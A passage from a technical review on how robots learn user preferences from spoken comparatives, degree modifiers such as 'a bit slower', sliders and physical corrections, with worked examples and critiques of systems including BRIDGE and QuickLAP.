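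Ten people then worked with a real robot arm. One version learned from their pushes, and the other gave way and then returned to its original path. Participants used less force and spent less time correcting the version that learned. On a seven-point scale where higher scores meant less effort, they rated it 5.1, against 1.25 for the other version. They found the two about equally predictable. The study shows that keeping a correction helps during a task, but the robot didn't have to use what it learned in a new scene. Within one scene, storing the edited path might have helped as well.

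Weights have a clearer advantage when the scene changes, as it does under the shelf, if the user trades one feature against another. If the user wants a particular speed, a robot with learned weights would do worse than one that kept to that speed.

The features also have to capture the user's reason. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that sees people keep a coffee cup away from a laptop. It may learn to avoid laptops, even though the people wanted to keep liquids away from anything that water could damage. Its weight on distance from the laptop would be useless near a different device and misleading when the robot carried something dry. *GIFT* uses a language model to infer the intention behind the demonstrations and match new objects to familiar ones that play the same role, without changing the learned reward. In four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects,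 this method worked better than matching objects by appearance or by the similarity of their names.

A robot can also remember corrections without using a reward. The 2023 system that distilled knowledge from corrections needed fewer corrections in later tasks than the methods it was compared with. In *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills*, Christie, Dai and colleagues (2026) store remarks such as "no, go higher" as text, together with code from successful attempts. A language model merges related remarks into more general advice. For example, it might turn a complaint that the robot hit the table into a rule about keeping a safe height above the table.

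Twenty people gave this system 224 corrections on 20 simulated tasks. The robot then succeeded in 78% of attempts at five new tasks, up from about 30% with an empty memory. A version that skipped the merging step succeeded in 42%, partly because it retrieved irrelevant or conflicting advice. On a real arm, where people could give up to five further corrections per attempt, the full system succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 60% for a version of the 2023 system with the same stored corrections.

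These tasks, such as pouring from a can or closing a bottle, mostly tested whether the robot could do the job at all. Advice in words is less precise about trade-offs. "Keep a safe height" doesn't specify how much speed to give up for extra clearance, so the language model would have to decide that again under the shelf.

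## How much "a bit" and "much too" should change

People rarely say just "slower". They say "a bit slower", "much slower" or "way too fast". These degree modifiers, words or phrases for how large a difference is, seem to give the robot the step size it was missing. Several of the systems described so far, including ExTraCT and ChatMPC, discard them. That loses useful information only if people use the modifiers consistently enough for a robot to assign numbers to them, and if it is clear what those numbers measure.

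### A gap or a limit

Linguists analyse comparatives as claims about degrees on a scale. In "10 feet taller than the Empire State Building", an example from Kennedy and McNally (2005), "10 feet" gives the size of the gap between two heights. A set of formal definitions called *Differential Comparative Semantics* has a rule for this, which amounts to

A is taller than B by d exactly when μ(A) − μ(B) = d

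where μ is the measured property, here height. When a user says "a bit slower", the gap lies between the speed of the motion the robot has just shown and the speed of the one the user wants, and d is small.

"Too fast" compares a motion with a limit rather than with a second motion. *The Meaning of Too, Enough, and So... That* (2003) treats "too" as a comparison between two extents. In *On the role of causation in sufficiency and excess*, Erlewine (2025) summarizes the usual account, in which the measured degree strictly exceeds a maximum for some purpose. A modifier then measures the excess. If a spoon passes 12 cm above a plate and the limit is 10 cm, it is 2 cm too high.

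The amount by which a motion is too fast can be much smaller than the change the user wants. Suppose the user in the running example, whose ideal speed is 0.6, will accept any motion that earns at least 0.99 of the best possible reward. Along the edge of what the robot can do, this allows speeds from 0.48 to 0.71. The robot moves at 0.8, so it is too fast by 0.09, but the user would most like it to be slower by 0.2. "A bit too fast" and "quite a bit slower" are therefore both accurate. If the robot corrected only the excess, it would slow to 0.71, the fastest speed the user accepts. It should treat "much too fast" as indicating the minimum reduction in speed, and "much slower" as an estimate of the full reduction.

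Because "too" refers to a purpose, it may also concern only the present scene, as with the full cup. Erlewine argues for replacing the maximum with an account based on causation. That might suit a robot with coupled features, since a user who complains about speed may really object to its effect on the clearance.

### From a change in speed to a change in weight

Either way, the modifier sizes a feature of the motion. Nobody who says "a bit slower" has a number in mind for the speed weight, so a robot that learns weights has to convert. In the running example, with the clearance weight held at 0.6, the speed weight that produces a given speed is

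speed weight = 0.6 × speed / √(1 − speed²)

For cuts from the robot's speed of 0.8, this gives:

| Wanted cut in speed | New speed | Speed weight needed | Cut in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

Slowing the robot by four times as much takes only about two and a half times the cut in weight. The cut needed also depends heavily on the robot's starting speed. Slowing from 0.98 to 0.88 means lowering the weight by 1.84, but slowing from 0.2 to 0.1 means lowering it by only 0.06. The best motion has speed and clearance in the same proportion as their weights, and there is hardly any clearance near full speed, so a small change in speed there changes the proportion a great deal. A table that assigned "a bit" a fixed change in weight would therefore produce barely visible corrections at some speeds and very large ones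 at others, even with the scale of the weights fixed.

A real robot has no such formula for its motions, but it can search. Suppose it plans one motion with speed weight w₁ and another with w₁′, leaving its other weights alone, and the motions have speeds s and s′. Each motion scores at least as high as the other under its own weights. Adding these two inequalities gives

(w₁ − w₁′)(s − s′) ≥ 0

so the planned speed never falls when the speed weight rises. The robot can try a weight, plan, see whether the motion is still too fast, and halve the interval until it finds the speed it wants. This costs a planning run per trial. It also fails if the wanted motion doesn't exist. With only a handful of motions to choose from, the gentlest available response to "a bit slower" may be a dramatic one.

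With more features, the speed the user wants no longer determines the weights. In the example with smoothness, where the feasible motions fill part of a ball, every weight vector at the same angle from the speed axis leads to the same speed. The robot can infer that angle from the modifier, but not whether to favor clearance or smoothness. The modifier therefore doesn't help a user who wants a smoother motion and says "slower".

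### Putting vagueness into the likelihood

A robot need not treat "a bit" as an exact amount. Let s be the speed it has shown and s*(w) the speed of its best motion under weights w, so that a user with those weights wants the speed to fall by s − s*(w). If each modifier m has a typical change μ and a spread σ, the robot can judge weights by

P(m | w) ∝ exp(−(s − s*(w) − μ)² / (2σ²))

The modifier sets the mean of the change the person wants, and its vagueness sets the variance. The robot then updates its beliefs as it does with a soft cut.

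Take two users who would both call the robot's speed of 0.8 too high. One has weights at 53.1° and wants it to fall by 0.2. The other has weights at 40° and wants it to fall by 0.03. With some invented values for the modifiers, the formula gives:

| Remark | μ | σ | User at 40° | User at 53.1° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a bit slower" | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| "much slower" | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.41 |

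A hard cut on "slower" keeps both users, so it does not distinguish between them. "A bit" favours the user at 40° by three to one, while "much" favours the other by eight to one.

The bell curve also gives some probability to a change in the wrong direction, about 2% for "a bit slower" if all changes were equally likely beforehand. A designer can keep this as an allowance for mistakes or set the curve to zero there. With the curve set to zero there, a very large σ leaves only the information that the user wants less speed. This is the half-space constraint again, so the dispute over degree words is about how large σ should be.

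A rough calculation shows that a modifier adds much information only if its spread is small. Suppose that after "slower" every speed from 0 to 0.8 is equally likely to be the best one. A modifier with a spread of 0.05 then adds nearly two bits, about as much as halving the range twice. With a spread of 0.15 it adds less than 0.4 of a bit, and with a spread well above 0.2 it adds almost nothing.

### What people mean by these words

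The psychologist Norman Cliff looked for a simple rule behind such words in the 1950s. Cliff (1955), in *The Relation of Adverb-Adjective Word Combinations to Their Components*, proposed a "law of word mixture" for combinations like "extremely pleasant", and followed it up in *Adverbs as Multipliers* (1959). Under this law, each adverb has a number that multiplies the intensity of whatever adjective it goes with:

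intensity of "extremely pleasant" = multiplier of "extremely" × intensity of "pleasant"

Cliff concluded from people's judgments that words such as "slightly" and "extremely" can act as stable multipliers. If comparatives worked the same way, a robot that lowers its speed by 0.2 for "slower" and treats "slightly" as one half would lower it by 0.1 for "slightly slower". The robot would need one number per modifier and one per feature, so ten modifiers and five features would require 15 numbers instead of one for each of the 50 pairs.

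However, Cliff planned to use the law to redefine which words it covered, so a word that didn't follow it would be excluded instead of counting as evidence against it. The law also concerns adjectives such as "pleasant", whereas "slower" already compares two speeds.

Later work is less encouraging. In *Testing the multiplicative hypothesis of intensifiers*, Wright, Gaskell and O'Muircheartaigh (1995) found that when the same people judged phrases with different intensifiers, the effects did not fit a multiplicative model. They also cite earlier research in which different people saw different intensifiers and the choice often made little difference. Similarly, a robot with a new user hears "much slower" without knowing what that person would have called "a bit slower". Once it has heard both, the contrast may be more informative than either phrase alone.

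Nouwen describes Bennett and Goodman's more radical view that intensifiers have no meaning of their own. A longer phrase takes more effort to say, and listeners infer that the speaker had a reason for the effort, so they assume a higher degree. On this view, there would be no fixed value of "extremely" for a robot to learn, because the word's effect would depend on what else the speaker could have said.

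Bendeck, Bromley and Setlur (2024), in *SlopeSeeker*, collected numbers for words that are closer to a robot's concerns. They were building a search tool for charts, with queries such as stocks that "increased slowly", and asked people at an analytics software company to match phrases with arrows at different angles. Each participant first chose one arrow for a plain verb such as "falling", then arrows for the same verb with each of four adverbs. The 32 people who labelled phrases with adverbs gave about 62 labels each on average. Dividing the angle for the longer phrase by the angle for the plain verb gives a multiplier, and these were the most common values:

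| Adverb | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| slowly | 0.4 |
| gradually | 0.6 |
| quickly | 1.3 |
| sharply | 1.5 |

The values are peaks of distributions over people and verbs, and individual answers could differ considerably from them. In the paper's worked example, one participant's "dropping" was at 48° below the horizontal and "sharply dropping" at 88°, for a multiplier of 1.8. This is a ratio of angles, although Bendeck and colleagues call it 1.8 times steeper. The second line falls about 26 times as far in the same time, so a robot that applied these multipliers to speed would be scaling the wrong quantity.

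The method also guaranteed some effect for every adverb. Participants could not give a verb with an adverb the same arrow as the verb alone, and the researchers deleted answers in which "slowly" made a line steeper or "quickly" made it flatter. These rules, together with one that dropped verbs placed at 0°, removed 6.6% of the pairs. The arrows were about 15° apart, so for a verb at 45° the nearest permitted choices gave multipliers of about 0.67 and 1.33, close to the results for "gradually" and "quickly". Participants who felt that "quickly" added nothing to "plunging" had to discard the phrase or give it a different slope. Participants discarded 144 of the 2,005 labels as meaningless. These included at least one phrase for 28 of the 31 verbs, but other participants gave every one of those phrases an angle.

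The study makes it plausible that people share a rough sense of which adverb is stronger. But its adverbs describe how fast something falls, while "a bit slower" describes a change from a motion the user has just watched, so the study's data don't determine σ for such corrections.

### The numbers a language model chooses

Robot designers increasingly use language models to turn words like "a bit" into amounts. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) measured how Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, responds to ten intensity words, from "slightly" to "drastically". The model had to divide working time among three tasks, with shares adding up to 100%, and enter the shares as numbers in a software tool, so it had to give exact amounts. Tabach sorted the words into six tiers of strength using a standard grammar of English as a guide, but only three of the ten appear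 in that grammar's own lists, and Tabach had not yet checked the order with people.

In one condition the model received only a sentence such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation". In the other it also received innovation's current share, which took ten values from 0% to 89%. Tabach ran every combination 30 times at each of two temperatures, 0 and 0.7 (a higher temperature makes a model's output more random). There were 6,620 runs in total, including 20 control runs that asked for exact numbers, which the model reproduced correctly.

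Without the current share, the model's numbers still roughly followed the order of the words. At temperature 0, their rank correlation with the words' tiers was 0.845. But the ten words had only five different medians. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50%, the stronger words gave 60%, 65% or 70%, and "moderately" gave the lowest, 45%. Tabach suggests that the model may have taken "moderately" as a call for restraint.

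This condition doesn't really test comparatives, because the prompt gives no baseline. If innovation already took up 55% of the time, an answer of 50% to "slightly more" would be a cut. Tabach also notes that every condition included an intensity word, so 50% might be the model's usual answer to any request for more.

Once the model knew the current share, the words mattered a great deal when there was plenty of room to increase it and very little otherwise:

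| Current share | Gap between weaker and stronger words |
|---|---|
| 0% and 5% | about 40 points |
| 50% | 5 points |
| 75% | none |

At 75%, all ten words led to 80%. At 89%, the model made a small increase for every word up to "moderately", in all 30 runs for each word. For "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" it never changed anything, and it usually explained that the shares had to add up to 100%. "Dramatically" produced a change in one run of 30, but "drastically" did so in 28, with a median of 91.2%. A user could hardly guess that the choice between these last two words would decide whether anything changed. The higher temperature made the answers vary more but didn't restore the lost distinctions between words.

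Tabach also reports that the starting share accounted for about ten times as much of the variation in the model's answers as the word did (0.782 against 0.079 on a rank-based measure). This comparison overstates the problem, because the answers are final shares, which depend on the starting share even if every word has a constant meaning. If a program always added 5 points for the weakest word, 40 for the strongest and evenly spaced amounts in between, the starting share would still account for about 87% of the variance over Tabach's ten starting values, ignoring the ceiling at 100%. The shrinking gap between weak and strong words is better evidence of unstable meanings. Some shrinking is sensible, since there is little left to add near a limit, but most of the gap had already disappeared at a share of 50%, when half of the range was still free.

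A robot could fail to distinguish "a bit slower" from "much slower" when the user is making fine adjustments at low speed. The study doesn't establish that this would happen, since it covers one model and only requests for more. Tabach plans to test other models, requests for less and human participants. People given the same task might not distinguish the words clearly either.

### Doubling and halving

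A designer can reduce the model's freedom by telling it what an unmodified correction means. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, did this in BRIDGE, a system that lets people adjust an assistive robot by voice while it moves. "Faster" doubles the speed and "slower" halves it, and the same factors apply to force. If the user adds a modifier such as "a little", "slightly", "a lot" or "way too", the language model, GPT-4.1, uses its own judgment to choose a different factor, between about 1/3 and 3. BRIDGE changes the current motion and has no reward weights, but a robot that learns them could take the resulting speed as its target and find the weight that produces it. It shouldn't apply the factor directly to the weight, because in the running example halving the speed weight lowers the speed only to 0.55. To halve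 the speed, the robot would have to cut the weight to about a third.

An advantage of using factors is that they change small quantities less than large ones. Halving takes 0.4 off a speed of 0.8 but only 0.1 off a speed of 0.2, and it can never produce a negative speed. But factors only suit quantities with a natural zero, such as speed and force, and a position in space has none. For "closer to my elbow", BRIDGE instead applies an imaginary pull towards the elbow and scales its strength. In the paper's formula, the shift in the path is proportional to a factor that is always above 1 for a pull and is 2 by default, so even the slightest "closer" moves the path more than half as far as the default.

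The running example also shows why such a rule needs modifiers. With only "slower" and "faster", the robot can go from 0.8 to 0.4 and back to 0.8, but it never reaches the 0.6 the user wants. It overshoots repeatedly, as it would with a fixed additive step. If the user says "a bit faster" after the drop to 0.4 and the model picks a factor of 1.5, the robot reaches exactly 0.6.

Wang and colleagues tested BRIDGE with 18 people aged 74 to 90, only two of whom had experience with autonomous robots. A mobile robot with one arm scratched their forearm, fed them applesauce and wiped their arm with a dry washcloth. Each person did every task with three versions of the system. The first adjusted the motion and replied aloud, either confirming the change or asking what the person meant. The second adjusted the motion in silence. The third paused whenever somebody spoke, then carried on as before.

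With the two versions that responded to corrections, participants brought the scratching tool to its target and made the feeding three to four times as fast. They rated both versions far above the unresponsive one for task success and control, with no significant difference between the two. The spoken replies made the robot seem more interactive and its changes easier to notice, and every participant preferred having them. On average, the robot applied a correction 1.7 seconds after the person stopped talking.

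So older people without training can steer a robot using a doubling rule and a language model's interpretation of modifiers such as "slightly". The study doesn't show how much the modifiers contributed, because no version ignored them and doubled or halved every time. The feeding task would have been a weak test of this anyway, because Wang and colleagues deliberately made the robot slow so that people would speed it up, and two plain requests for "faster" already give a factor of four.

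In the washing task, participants could choose whatever force they liked. They rated their success highly even with the version that ignored them, and the difference from BRIDGE was not significant. Some said they had felt the force change when it hadn't. If people can't tell whether the force changed at all, their ratings are poor evidence that the robot changed it by the right amount.

### Strength of preference on a slider

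A slider lets people express size without words. In scale feedback, which Wilde and colleagues proposed in 2021, a person watches two motions and uses a slider to show how strongly they prefer one of them. The slider measures a difference in reward, whereas "much slower" describes a difference in speed.

The user in the running example gains only 0.04 in reward when the robot goes from its own motion to the ideal one. If the end of the slider stands for the difference between the best and worst possible motions, which is 1 for this user, an honest answer barely leaves the middle, although the user wants a quarter of the speed gone. The reading is very informative all the same. With weights of length 1, it gives the equation

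−0.2w₁ + 0.2w₂ = 0.04

and the only solution without negative weights is the true one, (0.6, 0.8). A plain choice between the two motions would have shown only that the clearance weight is larger than the speed weight. The robot doesn't have to convert speeds into weights either, since the slider measures their weighted sum directly. If the user sets it at 0.05 by mistake, the inferred best speed is 0.57 instead of 0.60, which is a small error.

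A slider requires the user to have two real motions to compare and a free hand. Someone watching a single motion has nothing to compare it with and may not want to stop and operate a slider. Speech is easier, but it can mix up how large an error is with how much it matters to the person. Someone afraid of a spill may say "way too fast" when the robot is only slightly too fast. If the robot interprets this as a large excess in speed, it will slow down far more than the person wanted.

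### The case for ignoring size

A robot can also ignore the modifier and use only the direction. "A bit slower" and "much slower" both ask for less speed, and that remains true even if the speaker uses "a bit" loosely. Some people may add "a bit" just to be polite. Jin and colleagues' participants needed fewer than four corrections per successful round when the robot used directions alone, which leaves limited room for improvement. Misinterpreting the modifier can also do more harm than ignoring it. If the robot assumes a spread of 0.05 for "a bit" but the user wants the speed to fall by 0.4, the robot will treat the true weights as extremely implausible, and it may need several more corrections to recover them.

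However, a robot that uses only the direction of a correction will sometimes overshoot badly, as it did with the user at 40°. Yang and colleagues' unit-length sentence vectors have a similar problem with small changes.

The robot could instead use the direction to decide which weights to rule out, and the modifier only to decide which of the remaining weights to try next. After "a bit slower" at 36.9°, it would keep every angle up to 90° but try 45.6°, where the speed is 0.7, instead of jumping to the middle of the range at 63.4°. The user at 40° would then lose 0.005 of the best possible reward, compared with 0.08 after the jump. The user at 53.1° would lose 0.009, down from 0.04 before the correction. If "a bit" was misleading and the user says "slower" again, the robot has ruled out only 16% of the range, whereas the middle guess would have ruled out half. The misunderstanding therefore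 adds about one correction but doesn't rule out the true weights.

People can also adapt to the robot. Someone who sees that "a bit" always cuts the speed by a tenth may soon choose words accordingly, whatever they would have meant by "a bit" in conversation. This favours fixed sizes, like those in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, over a language model that might interpret the same word differently at different speeds.

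### An experiment to settle it

The most important quantity, σ, is easy to measure. Participants would watch a robot move, say how they would correct it, and then turn a dial until the speed suited them. They would speak first so that the dial's reading couldn't influence their choice of words. Each trial would pair a remark with the change the person wanted. Repeating the trial from different starting speeds would show whether "a bit" is closer to a fixed amount or a fixed proportion, and how much of the spread is between people rather than within one person's use of the phrase.

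A learning experiment would then compare robots that hear the same free speech and use the same learning rule. One would use the modifiers, another would replace each modifier with a typical size chosen from the dial data, and a third would swap the modifiers at random among remarks that asked for the same direction. The third robot is needed because any variation in step size can break a cycle like the one between 0.8 and 0.4, even if the sizes are unrelated to what the user said. The experiment should also include a robot that cuts by direction alone, since it is the strongest competitor. Participants would need their own targets, and the robot would have to start close to the target in some rounds and far from it in others. If it always started far away, "much" would always be right and would give the robot no new information.

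Because of what happened in Wang and colleagues' washing task, the experimenters should count corrections and measure how far the final speed is from the dial setting, rather than rely on ratings. They should also analyse early and late rounds separately to detect people adapting to the robot. If the spread is near 0.05 in the running example's units, a modifier on the first remark could reduce the number of corrections by as many as two. At 0.15, the average reduction would be less than half a correction, and the experiment would need a great many participants to detect it.

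## Spoken comparatives and physical corrections compared

Someone who wants a robot arm to slow down can say "slower" or physically hold the arm back. The word identifies which feature to change but not by how much. Holding the arm back changes the motion by a measurable amount, but it also changes features the person wasn't thinking about. The main difficulty with physical corrections is working out which of these changes the person meant. A word can often make this clear, so some newer systems combine speech with physical corrections.

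### From a push to a feature difference

Bajcsy and colleagues start from the force that a person applies to the arm. The robot uses it to guess the intended trajectory, the motion it assumes the person wanted:

ξ_H = ξ_R + c A⁻¹U

Here ξ_R is the robot's planned motion, and U lists the person's force at each time step, which is zero except at the moment of the push. The matrix A⁻¹ spreads the push over the neighbouring time steps, so the path bends smoothly instead of jumping to one displaced point and back. The constant c sets how far it bends. The robot then measures the features of the planned and corrected motions and adds the difference, multiplied by a step size, to its current estimate of the weights, as in coactive learning.

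A probability model justifies this update. It assumes that people favour trajectories that earn a high reward but stay close to the robot's own, since large corrections take effort. The effort depends on the two trajectories but not on the weights, so it does not affect the robot's estimate of which weights best explain the push.

The robot needs a constant to convert the size of a push into a change in weights. The designer chooses both c and the step size. Doubling c roughly doubles the feature difference, and doubling the step size doubles the update. If the arm is stiffer, a person must push harder to move it the same distance, and the formula would turn the harder push into a larger update. A push does let the robot compare features, because it may change one of them three times as much as another.

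This scheme handles speed badly because the intended trajectory starts and ends at the same places and times as the original. If someone holds the arm back for a moment, it has to move faster afterwards to arrive on time, so its average speed doesn't fall. Pushing the arm into a detour even raises its average speed, because the path gets longer. A person can express a preference about timing by saying "slower", but Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledge that learning such preferences from physical corrections would need a different way of inferring the intended trajectory.

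### Which change did the person mean?

Suppose the arm in the running example can recognise when a person wants it to slow down for the whole motion. It now has a third feature, elbow height. The feasible motions fill part of a ball, so the best motion's features are in the same proportions as the weights. The robot currently estimates the weights as 0.8 for speed, 0.6 for clearance and 0.5 for elbow height. The user's true weights are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5, so the elbow weight is already right.

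The user holds the arm back to slow it. The hand rises and the elbow sags, which gives a feature difference of (−0.2, +0.2, −0.3). With a step size of 1, the new weights are (0.6, 0.8, 0.2). The weights for speed and clearance are exactly right, but the elbow weight has fallen by more than half. The robot's next motion gives the user 96.5% of the best possible reward, slightly less than the 96.8% before the correction.

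The extra clearance is a side effect that this user welcomes and the sagging elbow is an accident, but the feature difference doesn't distinguish between them. The accident breaks the model's assumption that the intended trajectory is better than the original. Under the user's true weights, the pushed motion earns 0.11 less reward than the robot's own, so a robot that treated the push as a hard cut would rule out the true weights.

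This problem could not arise in Bajcsy and colleagues' user study, because each task had only one weight to learn. Bajcsy, Dragan and two colleagues at Rice University addressed it the following year in *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*. Their robot assumes that a person means each push to change a single feature, and it updates only that feature's weight. A later push can change a different feature.

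*Physical Interaction as Communication*, the longer journal article that includes this work, explains how the robot chooses the feature. In principle, the robot would compute how slightly raising each weight would change its planned motion, then pick the weight whose effect best matches the push. This takes too long while the arm is moving, so the robot instead picks the feature that changed most.

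In the example, the shortcut picks elbow height, the one feature the user did not want to change. The full calculation would have picked clearance because it accounts for trade-offs between the features. A robot that also heard "slower" could keep only the change in speed.

| What the robot learns from | New weights | Share of best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0.8, 0.6, 0.5) | 96.8% |
| Every change in the push | (0.6, 0.8, 0.2) | 96.5% |
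| Only the largest change | (0.8, 0.6, 0.2) | 93.0% |
| Only the change in speed | (0.6, 0.6, 0.5) | 99.0% |

The largest change is often the intended one. In the journal article's simulation, a person wanted a cup carried closer to the table but tended to pull it towards their own body by accident. They had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated one at a time. The two rules behaved identically when the simulated person made no such errors.

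### Twelve people and a cup

The researchers then compared the rules in a study of 12 people, 11 of whom had technical backgrounds. A robot arm carried a cup across a table, and its reward included the cup's orientation and distance from the table. Only the table weight was wrong in one task, while both weights were wrong in the other. Participants saw the original and desired motions beforehand and knew which rule the robot was using.

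When both weights were wrong, updating one weight at a time produced more accurate final weights and a better final motion than updating all of them at once. When only the table weight was wrong, updating one at a time preserved the cup's orientation better, but the final distance from the table was significantly less accurate. This may be because it discarded the useful part of pushes that tilted the cup more than they lowered it.

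In both tasks, the robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction when it changed one weight at a time. Participants also reported less need to undo what it had learned. But their corrections took no less time or force, and the robot's motions while learning were about equally good overall. According to the 2018 abstract, reprinted in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), people teaching one feature at a time "perform better, especially in tasks that require changing multiple features". The detailed results support this mainly for the task with two wrong weights.

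The effort a physical correction takes is another clue to what the person meant. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) proposes that if an easier correction would have changed the objective in the same way, the person probably meant something else, or nothing at all. For example, someone who holds back the robot's hand probably isn't trying to lower its elbow, since pressing on the elbow would have been easier. Speech doesn't provide this clue, because "slower" takes no more effort to say than "higher".

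Later pushes can help too. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* argues that successive corrections are connected and may make sense only when the robot considers them together. The user in the example might notice the sagging elbow and lift it again. If the robot updates every weight, the two elbow changes cancel out and the speed change remains. If it updates only the weight of the feature that changed most, it lowers the elbow weight, raises it again and learns nothing about speed.

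### What the word leaves open

The robot can infer from "slower" that it should leave the elbow weight unchanged, but the 0.2 in the last row of the table came from the push. With the word alone, the robot would have to get an amount from something else, such as a default step or a degree modifier.

Even if the default step were 0.2, the word would not always be better than the push, because the push corrects both weights while the word corrects only the speed weight and leaves the clearance weight too low. If the elbow had sagged by less than about 0.17, learning from every change in the push would have given the user more reward than lowering the speed weight alone. In this example, the push is the better signal as long as the accidental change is somewhat smaller than the changes the user wanted.

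A push also happens at a particular place, so it shows which part of the motion the person noticed, while "farther from the table" doesn't specify a part. Mehta and Losey, who combine several kinds of physical teaching in one system, describe corrections as a way to focus on fine-grained aspects of a motion. However, the robot loses most of this detail when it adds up each feature over the whole motion. It retains the place only if it has a feature tied to that place, such as speed near the table edge.

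Finally, a spoken comparative such as "slower" leaves the planner to determine how other features of the motion change. A physical push shows the robot a particular combination of changes, but the person may not want all of them.

Metz and colleagues ran a larger comparison of feedback about features and feedback about motions. In simulation, they trained rewards on six types of feedback, with 10,000 examples of each, and tested them in ten environments. Descriptive feedback generally gave the best results, ahead of corrections. But each description gave a numerical reward, calculated from the true reward, for a cluster of similar states and actions, which is far more information than "slower" contains. The corrections were also much cleaner than real pushes, because they came from expert controllers and the researchers kept only those that improved the motion.

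### How QuickLAP combines the two

Abi Nader and colleagues designed QuickLAP for people who speak while they make a physical correction. The language model GPT-4o receives the person's words and a list of how much the correction changed each feature. It returns a relevance mask, with 1 for each feature the remark concerns and 0 for the others. In response to a second request, which also includes the current weights, the model returns a proposed shift in each feature's weight and a confidence between 0 and 1 that the shift is right.

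The robot then chooses the change d in each weight that maximises

d × (feature difference) − Λd²/2 − (d − shift)²/(2σ²)

The first term comes from the physical correction and favours moving the weight in the same direction as the feature. The second holds the weight near its current value, and the mask sets its strength Λ. With the paper's settings, Λ is about 1 for a relevant feature and a million for an irrelevant one, which in practice freezes the irrelevant weight. The third term treats the shift as a noisy measurement of how much the weight should change. Its variance depends on the confidence m:

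σ² = k²(1 − m)² / (ε + m)²

Here k is a constant and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Because the expression is quadratic in d, its maximum has a simple formula, so the robot doesn't have to search for it:

d = (σ² × feature difference + shift) / (Λσ² + 1)

For the arm in the example, "slower" would give a mask of 1 for speed and 0 for clearance and elbow height. The push changed speed by −0.2. Suppose the language model proposes a shift of −0.5. If Λ and k are both 1 and ε is negligible, the result depends on the confidence as follows.

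| Confidence | σ² | Change in speed weight | Share of best reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81 | −0.20 | 99.0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.35 | 99.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.012 | −0.50 | 97.4% |

At low confidence, the robot follows the push, at high confidence it follows the language model, and in between it takes a weighted average of the two. If the push and the language model's shift were both −0.2, the change would be −0.2 at any confidence, so agreement between them doesn't produce a larger change.

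In this example, the user does worst when the language model is most confident, because a shift of −0.5 is too large. QuickLAP assumes that the proposed shifts are right on average and that the confidence reflects how reliable they are. Abi Nader and colleagues describe calibrating language models as an open problem. Choosing a step size for a comparative is still difficult, and QuickLAP leaves that choice to the language model, which is told how much the physical correction changed each feature.

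To keep the weights stable, the researchers also cap the shift at five times the size of the feature difference. A feature difference of −0.2 allows a shift of up to 1 in either direction, so the −0.5 in the example is within the cap. But if the physical correction leaves a feature unchanged, the cap is zero and the feature's weight can't change. For example, a driver who steers away from a cone and says "slower" without changing the car's speed would not change the speed weight. With this cap, QuickLAP cannot learn from a comparative alone, and Abi Nader and colleagues leave purely spoken corrections to future work.

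The cap limits the size of the shift but not its direction, so clear words can override a mistaken movement. In one of the user studies, a participant told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while steering towards it. If the feature difference is −0.2 and the shift is +0.5, a confidence of 0.9 raises the weight by 0.49, while a confidence of 0.1 lowers it by 0.19.

### Results in simulation

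The first test used the simulated arm task in which avoiding an obstacle often means moving away from the goal. A physical correction could therefore wrongly suggest that reaching the goal mattered less. The mean squared error between the normalised learned and true weights was 0.102 with physical corrections alone, 0.043 with the version Abi Nader and colleagues call "language only" and 0.044 with both signals.

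The relevance mask alone made almost no difference on the arm, with an error of 0.100. It helped more in four driving scenarios, where a simulated driver's main goal was to avoid traffic cones and other cars.

| Driving scenario | Physical only | Physical with mask | Both signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | 0.692 | 0.478 | 0.207 |
| Cone and puddle | 0.594 | 0.303 | 0.076 |
| Cone, puddle and car on three lanes | 0.450 | 0.418 | 0.347 |
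| Several of each on four lanes | 0.319 | 0.288 | 0.206 |

The paper's abstract gives a reduction in error of more than 70%, which holds only in the first two scenarios. The reduction was 23% and 35% in the others and 56% on the arm. After one driving correction, QuickLAP's average error was already lower than the other two methods' errors after four.

Some of this advantage may come from larger steps. With physical corrections alone, the change in a weight equals the feature difference, while the language model can output a change up to five times as large. The arm results fit this explanation, since the mask barely helped until the system also used the language model's shift. Testing a physical-only method with larger steps would show how much the words contributed.

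The "language only" version also used information from the physical correction. It left the correction out of the final formula, but the language model's prompt still included how much the correction had changed each feature. One of the six remarks in the arm test was "AHH!", which doesn't name a feature or a direction, so any useful update from it had to come from the other information in the prompt.

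Abi Nader and colleagues also tried giving the language model only the words, without the feature changes or current weights. The model could not identify what remarks such as "Stay away!" referred to, and the error was much higher than with the full system. This is their closest test of language alone, but it used vague remarks rather than ones like "farther from the cone", which specify a feature and a direction.

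The driving remarks ranged from "Be careful", with an average error of 0.28, to "Steer clear of the cone", with an average error of 0.17. More specific wording generally lowered the error. The researchers varied how specific the remarks were but not the degree of change they requested, so the results don't show whether QuickLAP would respond differently to "a bit farther from the cone" and "much farther from the cone".

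### Results with people

Twelve expert users then corrected a simulated arm with a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller that moves in three dimensions, while explaining their corrections aloud. The two versions with language learned more accurate weights than the physical-only version and differed little from each other.

The results changed when 15 non-experts corrected a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals. The full system had significantly lower error than the language-only and physical-only versions, and participants preferred it to both. They also found it more understandable and collaborative than the physical-only version, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable.

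The physical signal mattered more here partly because participants said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond directly to one of the car's features. When the language model has low confidence in its interpretation of such a remark, the full system relies more on the steering. The physical context can also clarify the words. When one participant pronounced "cone" as "coin", the language model interpreted the word correctly because there was a cone in the scene and no coin.

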